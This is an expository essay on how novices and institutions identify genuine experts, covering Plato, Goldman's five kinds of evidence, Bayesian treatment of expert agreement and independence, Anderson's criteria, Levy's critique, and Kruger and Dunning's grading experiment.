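# How Novices and Institutions Identify Genuine Experts and Breakthroughs

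## Why is it hard to recognise someone who knows more than you?

The problem of recognising expertise is how people who lack knowledge of a subject can tell who has it. Patients face it when they choose a surgeon, juries when two engineers contradict each other in court, and funding agencies when they choose among research proposals that their own staff could not have written. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

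In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates concludes that someone who doesn't know medicine cannot tell a real doctor from an impostor. His companion Critias has proposed that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know, and Socrates imagines a man who has this knowledge but knows no medicine. To test a doctor, the man would have to judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right. That requires knowing medicine, so only a doctor can do it. At this point in the dialogue, Socrates thinks that if people could find those who know and leave matters to them, households and states would run without error.

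The argument depends on the claim that it takes medical knowledge to judge whether a doctor has acted rightly. This is plausible for a prescription but much less so for a recovery, which the patient's family can see as well as anyone, although people also recover under bad doctors. How much a novice can learn about experts depends largely on how often expert work ends in a result as visible as a recovery.

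### What an expert is

Recent philosophical work on the problem mostly starts from Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which defines an expert in a domain as someone with more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Since most people may be badly wrong about the domain, Goldman also requires a substantial body of true beliefs, though he sets no exact threshold. An expert must also be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. Someone who knows the literature thoroughly but is wrong on the main questions counts as an expert only in a weak sense.

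A *reputational expert* is someone many people believe is an expert, rightly or wrongly. A *putative expert* is anyone who claims to be an expert or has that reputation. The second term is safer because the novice doesn't yet know whether the person deserves to be called an expert.

Other philosophers have questioned the definition. Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and gets an instant answer to whatever he asks. Max can give true answers to new questions, but he isn't a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they hold, their skill in reasoning from it, and a minimum level of competence. John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), had a more practical worry. If being an expert means having true views, then often nobody, including the experts,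 can tell who the experts are, because nobody can yet tell which views are true. He instead ties expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry, which outsiders have some chance of observing.

The choice among these definitions matters less to a novice than one might expect, because novices mostly cannot check whether someone meets them. Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), requires experts to have true beliefs, understanding, and the ability to form judgements without relying entirely on someone else, and points out that laypeople mostly cannot tell who meets these conditions. They have the same difficulty judging someone's evidence and reasoning skill.

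A *novice* in a field is a judge who has no opinions about it that he or she can trust enough to check an expert against. The label depends on the subject, so a professor of physics is a novice about heart valves. A *meta-expert* is someone who can judge who is an expert in a field. *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, similarly uses meta-expertise to mean skill in choosing between experts. For Goldman, meta-experts are mainly other experts, who rate their colleagues or certify them with degrees. The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for research on journalism, uses the word more broadly to include people who can judge who qualifies as an expert without being one in that field, though if Socrates is right, no such people exist.

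### Why colleagues have it easier

Scientists regularly judge each other using their own opinions about their field, a resource that novices lack. Goldman takes this point from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A chemist deciding how far to trust another chemist can compare his claims with what she already believes about the subject. If she cannot assess his work herself, she can ask colleagues whose judgement she has tested in that way before.

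Novices can't reliably identify an expert by checking whether the person agrees with them. Grundmann notes that laypeople hold few beliefs about specialised subjects, and that those few may be mostly false. A patient who judged doctors this way would prefer a quack who shared all of the patient's misconceptions to a good doctor who did not.

A novice may still be able to judge the person without judging the claims. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no useful opinion about who committed it, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and hear the results of an eye test. To judge someone who claims to understand monetary policy, a novice would need an equivalent of the eye test.

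### Claims that become checkable

Recognising someone who knows more than you is hard partly because you cannot check some of what they say. A statement is *esoteric* for a novice if he cannot check whether it is true, either because he does not understand it or because he understands it but has no way to find out, and *exoteric* if he can. Goldman's central observation is that the same statement can go from esoteric to exoteric over time.

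His example is an invented forecast that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell without having learned any astronomy. A novice who finds out that somebody made the forecast long before, and made many others that also came true, has good reason to think that this person has a source of knowledge the novice lacks, even if the novice never learns what it is.

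This answers the weak step in Socrates' argument. The family cannot say beforehand which treatment will work, but they can see it work, just as anyone can see that a mechanic has fixed a dead engine. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation in such cases, because a doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, whereas flipping a coin is enough to get about half of all yes-or-no questions right.

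Novices cannot always judge experts by their predictions. Experts in some fields make few predictions, and Grundmann lists history, mathematics and philosophy among these fields. In other fields, many predictions can be confirmed only by laboratory readings that an outsider could not interpret. A patient who has to choose a treatment this week cannot wait ten years for the facts to become clear to everyone, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often the expert witness has been right.

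### Choosing people, confirming results, betting on ideas

"Recognising expertise" covers at least three tasks, and they differ in what the judge has to go on.

A hospital that hires a surgeon is choosing a person to perform hundreds of future operations, and it can accept an occasional mistake. But choosing an expert well does not show that any particular claim the expert makes is true. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

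Confirming a finished result is different because the result can be inspected, and inspecting it may be far easier than producing it. It takes some patience to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a minute to check that 83 × 97 works, regardless of the reputation of whoever found the pair. Few results can be checked this completely. Someone who reads every line of a drug trial report still has to trust that the patients existed.

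When a funder backs a research proposal, no one can yet check whether the project will succeed. Even the leading people in the field can only guess, though they can guess better than a novice.

Success or failure at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others. A committee may have a very poor record of judging proposals and still be very good at finding gaps in a proof.

### The two kinds of error

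A judge can accept a bad candidate, which is a *false positive*, or reject a good one, which is a *false negative*. Fileva thinks that credentials, jobs and awards are the layperson's best guide to who is an expert, but gives an example of each error they can produce. Someone who got a professorship through bribes is a false positive. Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, was a false negative until institutions recognised him.

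When places are scarce, some false negatives are unavoidable. Suppose a hypothetical funder receives 1,000 proposals, 100 of which would lead to important work, and has money for 50. It would have to reject at least 50 of those 100 even if it judged every proposal correctly.

| | Would prove important | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rejected | 60 | 890 | 950 |
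| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This funder is a very good judge. Four in five of the proposals it accepts prove important, compared with one in ten of all proposals, and about 94 per cent of its rejections are correct. Yet it rejects 60 of the 100 important proposals, and even a perfect judge would have rejected 50. In general, when *G* good candidates compete for *K* places and *G* is larger than *K*, any judge must reject at least *G* − *K* good candidates.

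With enough money to accept 200 proposals, the funder might catch 80 of the important ones and miss only 20, but it would also pay for 120 that led nowhere. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the harm of missing an important proposal compares with the waste of funding a dud. A list of famous discoveries that reviewers once rejected is therefore weak evidence about their skill unless one also knows how many proposals they could accept and what else was submitted.

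### Citations as a measure of value

Counting false negatives requires a way to judge which work turned out to be good, and the usual stand-in is the number of times later papers cite it. Citation counts are appealing because they are public, they exist for most published research, and a novice can read them without understanding the papers. They also record the behaviour of people who do understand the papers. Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), calls citations a crude measure of agreement but accepts them as a good rough guide to esteem.

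However, esteemed researchers can be wrong, and citations are an imperfect measure of esteem because authors cite for many reasons. Grundmann observes that controversial papers and survey articles attract especially many citations, which need not reflect any special expertise in the people who wrote them. Authors can also cite a claim without checking it. Hardwig describes most footnotes that cite references as appeals to authority, so a thousand citations may represent very few independent checks.

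A worse problem is that citations cannot show what a whole field has missed, though they can show that one journal or funder missed something the rest of the field came to value. Levy expects group opinion to shape citation heavily, with scientists citing people their community takes seriously and ignoring those it regards as cranks. The community will usually be right about the cranks, but when it wrongly dismisses a piece of work, the resulting low citation count will make the dismissal look correct.

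### Is trust in experts blind?

Hardwig came close to holding that novices have no rational basis for trusting experts, because they cannot check what experts tell them. His layperson has not done the inquiry behind an expert's belief, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Such a person can expose only a few obvious quacks by asking the right questions. Asking other doctors about a doctor just adds another expert to rely on.

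Scientists are in the same position for much of their working lives. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how a given number in their paper was produced. In a later article, from 1991, Hardwig described this kind of trust as "at least partially blind".

Goldman replies to Hardwig that a novice can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones, though Hardwig made the same point in his 1985 article and called such beliefs rational. Their actual disagreement is about experts who contradict each other. Hardwig thinks a novice who has no way to rank the experts must suspend belief or pick a side on grounds that are not rational. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes have reasons to believe that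 one expert's case is better, and he lists five kinds of evidence that might supply them.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much is at stake. Two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question on which the novice starts at even odds. One expert is right 90 per cent of the time, the other 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. A novice who knows which is which should believe the better expert with probability

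(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

A novice who cannot tell them apart stays at 0.5, and has learned nothing from two people who both know a good deal.

The calculation treats an expert's word as evidence about the question itself. Hardwig denied that it is, arguing that a layperson's reasons for trust show only that the expert knows what he is talking about. Ben Almassi replies in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief is already evidence that the belief is true. Almassi is right if evidence is whatever should make a novice consider a claim more probable.

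Being unable to judge one's sources may not matter if someone else can make them reliable. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?* (2016), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij imagines Ted, who believes whatever his online sources tell him and knows nothing about their quality. Ted ends up with true beliefs if the sources are reliable, and if they aren't, they can be improved without changing Ted, much as schools vet teachers and textbooks so that pupils can simply believe what they are taught. This seems correct for Ted, but whoever vets the teachers still faces Socrates' question.

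Levy doubts that a true outsider can use Goldman's kinds of evidence to recognise an expert, because weighing that evidence properly takes expertise. He thinks people actually use it to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works well only if they started out trusting the right people.

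## What evidence can a novice use to choose between rival experts?

When two putative experts contradict each other, a novice who has to decide which of them to trust more faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the number of other experts who agree with each of them
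- appraisals by meta-experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman does not think the list is complete. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point out in *Non experts* (2023) that he also gives no details on how to combine the evidence. A novice who finds better credentials on one side and fewer conflicts of interest on the other has to decide alone how much each should count.

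### What a novice can learn from an argument

A hearer has what Goldman calls *direct* argumentative justification when he accepts a conclusion because he has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it. Someone who follows a proof line by line has this kind of justification. A novice seldom does, because he lacks the knowledge to judge many of an expert's premises, and because rival experts usually also disagree about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

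In *indirect* argumentative justification, the novice infers from the way an expert argues that she knows more than her opponent and is therefore more likely to be right. In Goldman's example, one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to all of her opponent's evidence, while the opponent rebuts nothing. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but a plausible explanation for the pattern is that the first expert knows more about the subject. Goldman calls this pattern *dialectical superiority* and says that he means more by it than skill in debating. He also gives some weight, though much less, to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since ready answers suggest that she has met the objections before.

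A polished speaker can seem to be the better expert, because the novice sees only that the speaker replied, and a bad reply is easier to produce than a good one. Goldman admits that coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites a warning from the legal scholar Scott Brewer that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay a lot for it, as in adversarial courts. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts can debate too. Grundmann doubts that anyone can make replies a reliable test, because a quack can score as well as an expert if the novice counts every reply, and the novice would have to be an expert himself to count only the good ones.

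A good performance in a debate is weaker evidence of expertise when someone with less expertise could have given it too. At a departmental seminar where nobody has rehearsed, a speaker who can answer every objection has probably thought about the subject for longer than one who cannot. When a speaker debates on television against an advocate whose employer has paid for weeks of preparation, both sides will have answers, and the novice learns almost nothing. Indirect justification is therefore a reasonable guide when nobody has much to gain from winning, but most disputes that reach the public don't meet that condition.

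### When does a second expert's agreement count?

A novice who can't judge the arguments can still count how many people agree with each expert, but Goldman thinks this often misleads. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, a fourth person repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible if all four heard it from the same source and none of them checked it.

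He makes the point exact with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the disputed claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another expert believes it too. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if H is true, divided by the probability of finding it if H is false. Multiplying the old odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds. For the two experts together, the ratio splits into two parts:

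P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left-hand bracket is the evidence the novice gets from X alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. The right-hand bracket compares how likely Y is to share X's belief when it is true with how likely Y is to share it when it is false. If these probabilities are equal, the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. They are equal for a blind follower, who always agrees with X, but also for someone who agrees with X 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, regardless of the truth. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

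Two experts are fully *conditionally independent* if, given whether H is true, one expert's opinion tells the novice nothing more about the other's. Such experts may still agree most of the time, so frequent agreement doesn't prove copying. Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree on at least two-thirds of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right.

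If a novice starts at even odds on H, and one expert's belief in H has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 3 to 1. The table shows the odds after another expert agrees.

| The other expert | Multiplies the odds by | New odds | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Independent, with a ratio of 3 | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Blind follower | 1 / 1 = 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Partial follower, who agrees 90% of the time if H is true and 60% if it is false | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | about 82% |

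The novice would learn more from the partial follower's dissent than from her agreement. The follower would dissent 10 per cent of the time if H were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false, so her dissent would divide the odds of H by four and lower the novice's confidence in it from 75 per cent to about 43.

Independence can also outweigh numbers. If a leader with a ratio of 3 and a hundred blind followers believe H, while two independent experts with the same ratio believe H is false, the novice should give the pair a 75 per cent chance of being right. Goldman says a novice should not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, and he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

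Novices may have some evidence about whether experts reached their views independently, even without knowing the subject. Goldman describes two ways an expert can reach a view that make her agreement with a colleague count, because either way she could have caught a mistake he had made. She may have taken a separate route, such as running her own experiment, or she may have started from his reasons, looked for objections he had missed, and found that none held up.

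### Can a follower's opinion be evidence?

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) rejects the *non-independence principle*, his name for the idea that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing to the one it depends on. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. One assumption, that the novice already knows how good the guru is, does look doubtful. If the novice doesn't know this, it may matter who has chosen to follow the guru.

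Suppose the novice thinks the guru is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time. If the novice starts at even odds on a claim, hearing the guru assert it should raise his confidence in it to 70 per cent. He then meets a follower who repeats everything the guru teaches but chose the guru with some care. The follower would have chosen to follow a good judge with probability 0.9 and a fraud with probability 0.3. Learning that this person follows the guru should raise the novice's confidence that the guru is a good judge from 50 to 75 per cent, and his confidence in the guru's claim from 70 to 80 per cent.

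So a follower who never questions the guru's teaching can still add evidence, and Coady is right to reject the principle in its general form. Goldman's formula gives the correct answer even here. Given what the novice doesn't know, the follower is more likely to repeat the claim if it is true (69 per cent) than if it is false (40 per cent), so his agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.7. It is a mistake to assume that blind repetition always makes the two probabilities equal, though it does if the follower would have followed anyone or if the novice already knows how reliable the guru is.

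Barnett reaches a similar result in reply to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that dependent opinions can add support. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad copies only people he has judged to be good at logic, and an onlooker does not know how he judged Beth, the copying is evidence that she is good at logic. If the onlooker already knows that Chad trusts Beth, the copying adds no evidence. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another when someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty.

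Even so, a thousand followers should not be counted as a thousand separate pieces of evidence, since most of them may have joined because others had. Coady draws on economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people decide in sequence and each reasonably copies earlier decisions instead of following their own evidence. Agreement among many people may therefore depend on the first few decisions.

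Coady still gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority. Goldman had considered a bolder proposal from the philosopher John Pollock, who suggested that a novice may treat experts as independent, and count them, until he has evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, and that novices can know this. His reply is a good reason not to count every expert as an independent opinion, but a novice may still lean towards the majority. If both camps seem equally reliable and equally prone to copying, the larger one will usually contain more independent opinions.

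Agreement between experts with complementary skills can even be stronger evidence than agreement between independent experts. When two independent experts who are each right five times in six agree, the probability that they are right is about 96 per cent. Barnett shows that this probability is higher if their skills complement each other so well that they rarely make the same mistake, and that it reaches 100 per cent if they never do. Agreement between an economist and an epidemiologist about a policy may therefore be better evidence than agreement between two epidemiologists.

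### Credentials and shared training

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university certifies a student once she has mastered the methods her teachers consider basic and believes what they take to be the fundamental facts. American courts have relied on similar reasoning. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with four considerations, which include general acceptance and peer review.

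If credentials are a form of agreement, they too are weaker evidence when the people who agree are not independent. Barnett shows that even people who have never met can lack independence. He imagines two rules of thumb for telling the sex of a chicken, each right 90 per cent of the time and impossible to misapply. One person judges by how the bird moves its head and says it is female, while millions of others judge by its strut and say it is male. A novice should consider both answers equally likely, because everyone who uses the strut rule would give the same answer, so the millions count as one person. Shared training could similarly make the members of a profession less independent, even if they never copy one another.

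Grundmann adds that certificates and awards mostly show what someone could do in the past. Both sides in a long dispute also tend to have them. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz and Robert Malone. Campaigners against established science recruited Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of Covid vaccines advertise the credentials of Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

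### Interests and biases

If the only difference a novice knows of between two experts is that one has a reason to mislead, he should trust the other. Goldman notes that such a reason is often among the easier things for a novice to find out about an expert. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 per cent of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

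A novice who knows these figures should find company-funded praise less persuasive. Suppose, for illustration, that half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Of every 100 company-funded reports, 95 avoided one, and at most 50 of those 95, or about 53 per cent, can have been right. For nonprofit reports the limit is 50 of 62, or about 81 per cent. The supposition may be wrong, since companies might mainly pay for analyses of drugs they have good reason to think will do well. The link between funding and conclusions could therefore be due to distortion, the choice of drugs or both.

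A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman says this can happen when a field excludes people with a certain point of view and so fails to collect the evidence they would have looked for. It can also happen when a field's members compete with neighbouring fields for money and exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. He also mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals is very much in doubt even though the profession puts great weight on credentials.

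A bias shared across a field is particularly bad for novices because it spoils several kinds of evidence at once. The expert's colleagues agree with her, the people who certified her share her assumptions, and none of her rivals within the field will object to the bias. The novice would have to hear the objection from an outsider, and then judge whether the outsider understood the field.

### Track records as a starting point

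Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some claims that they couldn't assess when an expert made them. Track records can also give novices a reason to trust credentials and agreement among experts. Once novices have seen a few people succeed repeatedly at something difficult, they can infer that those people's students have probably learned some of the same skills, and they can ask the proven experts whom else to trust.

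The inference weakens with each step, since some experts teach badly or certify carelessly, as Goldman says. Levy adds that an expert may visibly succeed at something other than what the novice needs to know about. A driver can tell that his new brake pads work, but this is poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether a mechanic recommends too many replacements, the driver would need to compare many drivers with similar habits. Someone ignorant of a subject can also pass some formal tests of forecasting records.

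A novice cannot judge experts by their forecasts until someone settles what actually happened, and in public controversies the experts may disagree about that too. Lockdowns during the Covid pandemic probably prevented many deaths from the virus, but they also slowed the economy, and Levy notes that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One estimate attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to that recession, while other work finds that overall death rates tend to fall during recessions.

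### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) gives citizens more practical instructions. She asks whether a democracy can base policy on science that most voters cannot assess. She thinks it can if ordinary people can judge whom to trust, and she assumes no more than a high-school education and access to the web.

| What to judge | What to look for |
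|---|---|
| Expertise | Position on a scale that runs from laypeople, through people with science degrees in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field |
| Honesty | Funding from someone with a stake in the claim, past fraud, cherry-picked data, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Responsibility | Avoiding peer review, ignoring refutations, promoting crackpot theories on other subjects or associating with crackpots |
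| Consensus | Reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, statements by bodies such as national academies |

Anderson gives sharply more weight to testimony from people who actively publish in the field, whose work others build on, or who lead it. She gives little weight to a PhD in another science when the subject is technical. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts have reached a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent. Her method is therefore little help to a juror who has to choose between two witnesses on a question that still divides their field.

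Anderson's most original test is for what she calls *dialogic irrationality*. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the original claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. But Anderson acknowledges that the denier would have passed the test by falsely replying that two of the animals were reptiles, because that reply has the form of a rational response.

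Anderson applied her criteria to climate change in April 2010, using only what she found through a simple web search for "global warming", mainly Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. She found a review of published papers in which 75 per cent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97 per cent agreed that human activity contributes significantly. Thirty-two national science academies had endorsed the theory.

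She also found a petition against it with 31,072 claimed signatures, a number that might impress someone who judges by head count. Only about 1,400 of the signatories claimed a PhD in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of these and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

Anderson's search shows that a layperson could have found good evidence about climate change in 2010 with little effort. It shows less about how well the criteria work in general, because Anderson chose one well-documented case and did the search herself. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide sources that laypeople can understand. That may be true, but her method then works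 only where somebody has already summarised the state of the field honestly and in plain language.

She also does not claim that people use the ability she describes. In polls, the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010. She blames misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to recognise people as experts when their conclusions suit one's own values.

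### Does it take an expert to apply the criteria?

Levy argued in *Erkenntnis* in 2024 that the evidence on such lists is real, but that using it in depth already takes expertise. Independence, for example, is hard for a novice to assess because scientists depend on one another all the time. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory that she has not tested herself, and she ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. Some of this dependence is sensible and some may be excessive, and the right amount differs between fields. To judge a climate sceptic's claim that the consensus is groupthink, a novice would need to know how much deference is normal among climate scientists.

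Conflicts of interest raise the same difficulty. Sceptics funded by industry accuse climate scientists of depending on grants. The usual answer is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy replies that gathering the evidence might take years and require many laboratories to cooperate, which would be hard to arrange for an unpopular idea. He does not believe climate scientists are as compromised as the sceptics, but he thinks a novice who was seriously unsure would struggle to tell.

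Levy argues that a novice who tries to settle which experts are properly independent, or whose funding has distorted their views, is judging matters inside the experts' field. He compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who passes judgement on questions in someone else's field. For example, a virologist who announces that lockdowns do more harm than good is probably unreliable, because the question is partly about economics. Levy argues that the novice has even less relevant knowledge than such an expert.

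A novice can get some evidence without the expertise needed for a full answer. Suppose the novice in the earlier example thinks the second expert is equally likely to be a blind follower or independent. If independent, she would believe H 60 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent when it is false. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, so the novice should raise the probability of H from 75 to 80 per cent, a smaller increase than if she were known to be independent.

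Levy could reasonably ask where the one half came from. Someone who trusts scientific institutions will think that scientists check each other's work, while someone who distrusts them may put the chance of independence close to zero, and both will have followed the formula correctly. This fits his view that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. His argument shows that the criteria cannot give a correct starting point to someone who trusts the wrong sources, but they may still be useful to someone who starts with reasonable, if vague, beliefs about how research works.

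Levy also remarks that disputes tend not to last when the experts' track records are easy to understand. If so, most of the remaining controversies are ones in which the available evidence has failed to persuade people, and Goldman's list is unlikely to settle them quickly for a novice. But it also implies that Goldman's criteria work in many ordinary cases, such as choosing between two mechanics when one has a much better record of repairs, and Levy accepts that they are useful there.

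### More optimistic replies

Dissenters often explain their absence from the journals by saying that editors shut them out. Anderson thinks outsiders can check this to some extent. If journals were rejecting sound papers, the dissenters could publish a large collection of them with the referees' comments and their own replies, and she says climate sceptics have not done so. Levy would presumably answer that a novice could not judge the papers, but the novice could still notice that no such collection existed.

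Grundmann's more general reply relies on institutions. He agrees with Levy that dialectical skill is weak evidence of expertise, and he thinks track records are useful only in a few fields. He also thinks relying on agreement among experts is circular, since the novice must first know who the experts are. He proposes that the novice count members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense and then go with a large consensus among them. He thinks laypeople know roughly that science at its best admits people with training or talent, lets them compete openly and rewards critical thinking.

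Grundmann says laypeople should withdraw this trust if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that a field has broken these rules. He mentions Nazi race theory and Lysenkoism, the doctrine that Soviet authorities imposed on biology. This safeguard would not protect laypeople from a field-wide bias that nobody has exposed.

Levy can accept most of this, because Grundmann's layperson also extends trust from an institution to its members. Levy and Grundmann disagree about whether the layperson has a good reason to trust the institution. Goldman's point about track records supplies one. He notes that nobody could have landed on the moon by guessing, and people who have seen what engineers and doctors can do have some evidence that scientific training produces knowledge. That evidence is much stronger for rocketry than for nutrition or macroeconomics, where outsiders rarely see such clear successes.

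Evidence about how people behave gives some support to both sides. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo compare Goldman's list with the work of Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who has reviewed research on how people evaluate what others tell them. According to Mercier, people put more trust in sources that have been right before, that the majority supports, and that have an incentive to be careful. These habits closely resemble Goldman's advice, which fits Levy's claim that most people don't need to be taught it. But people also prefer messages that agree with what they already believe, which doesn't help a novice whose beliefs about the subject are poor. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also stress that novices differ in how competently they assess messages and sources, whereas Goldman writes as if all novices were careful and unbiased. Experiments on lay judges can measure how far real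 people fall short of that standard.

Levy would rather improve the signals that reach people than train people to interpret them. He wants reliable news sources to reach more people and genuine experts to be more visible than charlatans. He observes that television viewers rarely look up the experts they see, and rely instead on a caption and their trust in the channel. Journalists therefore do much of the choosing. Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, cites a comparison of news coverage in nine countries in which experts made up 26 per cent of the sources in online media, 19 per cent in print and 10 per cent on television. Time, a science journalist, says that reporters often lack the competence to check what these experts tell them.

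## How well do people recognise ability greater than their own?

Most research on how people judge ability is about how they judge their own. The best-known experiment on judging other people's ability is in a paper about self-assessment, Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). The paper introduced the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which the people who do worst at a task overrate themselves the most. In one of its four studies, students also graded other students' tests.

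### Grading tests better than one's own

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. In each question, students decided whether an underlined phrase was correct or should be replaced by one of four rewordings. The bottom quarter averaged 9.2 correct answers and the top quarter 16.4.

Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back. Each received five tests that classmates had completed and had to say how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The five tests had the same average (13.3) and spread as the whole class, so most of them were probably better than a bottom-quarter student's own.

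The top quarter's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. A correlation of 1 would mean the grades rose exactly in line with the true scores, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The bottom quarter's grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the top quarter's by about 1.8. The weaker students were clearly worse at telling good tests from bad ones, but they still tended to give better tests higher grades.

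The students then reviewed their own tests and rated themselves again, estimating what percentage of their classmates they had beaten.

| | Before grading | After grading | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter, grammar ability | 67 | 63 | 10 |
| Bottom quarter, test score | 61 | 65 | 10 |
| Top quarter, grammar ability | 72 | 77 | 89 |
| Top quarter, test score | 70 | 80 | 89 |

Seeing better work did not reliably change how the bottom quarter rated themselves; both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The top quarter rated themselves more accurately afterwards, apparently because they had assumed that their classmates found the test as easy as they did. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reports the same contrast among medical students who watched videos of other students interviewing. But these self-ratings are less direct evidence than the grades, because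 a student might notice that a classmate's test is better and still not want to lower his opinion of himself.

### Why judging may take the same knowledge as doing

Kruger and Dunning's explanation resembles Socrates' argument about doctors. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice the mistake in their own writing or anyone else's. Poor performers therefore carry a "dual burden", because recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as giving one.

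A simple model shows what this would do to a grader. Assume that she marks an answer correct only if it matches her own, and that everybody's mistakes are spread randomly over the four wrong options. If she is right on a fraction *q* of the questions and the classmate on a fraction *a*, she will on average mark this fraction of his answers correct:

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)/4

If one test has 18 correct answers out of 20 and another has 10, a typical top-quarter student (*q* = 0.82) would score them at about 15 and 9. A typical bottom-quarter student (*q* = 0.46) would score them at about 9 and 6, seeing a gap of less than 3 questions where the true gap is 8. On a test this short, luck could easily hide or reverse such a small gap.

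The model also implies that a weak grader could still find the better candidate if she saw enough answers, because as long as she does better than guessing, she gives the better test a higher grade on average. But this depends on mistakes being random. If many people share a misconception, a grader who holds it will reward classmates who make the same mistakes, and a longer test will not help her.

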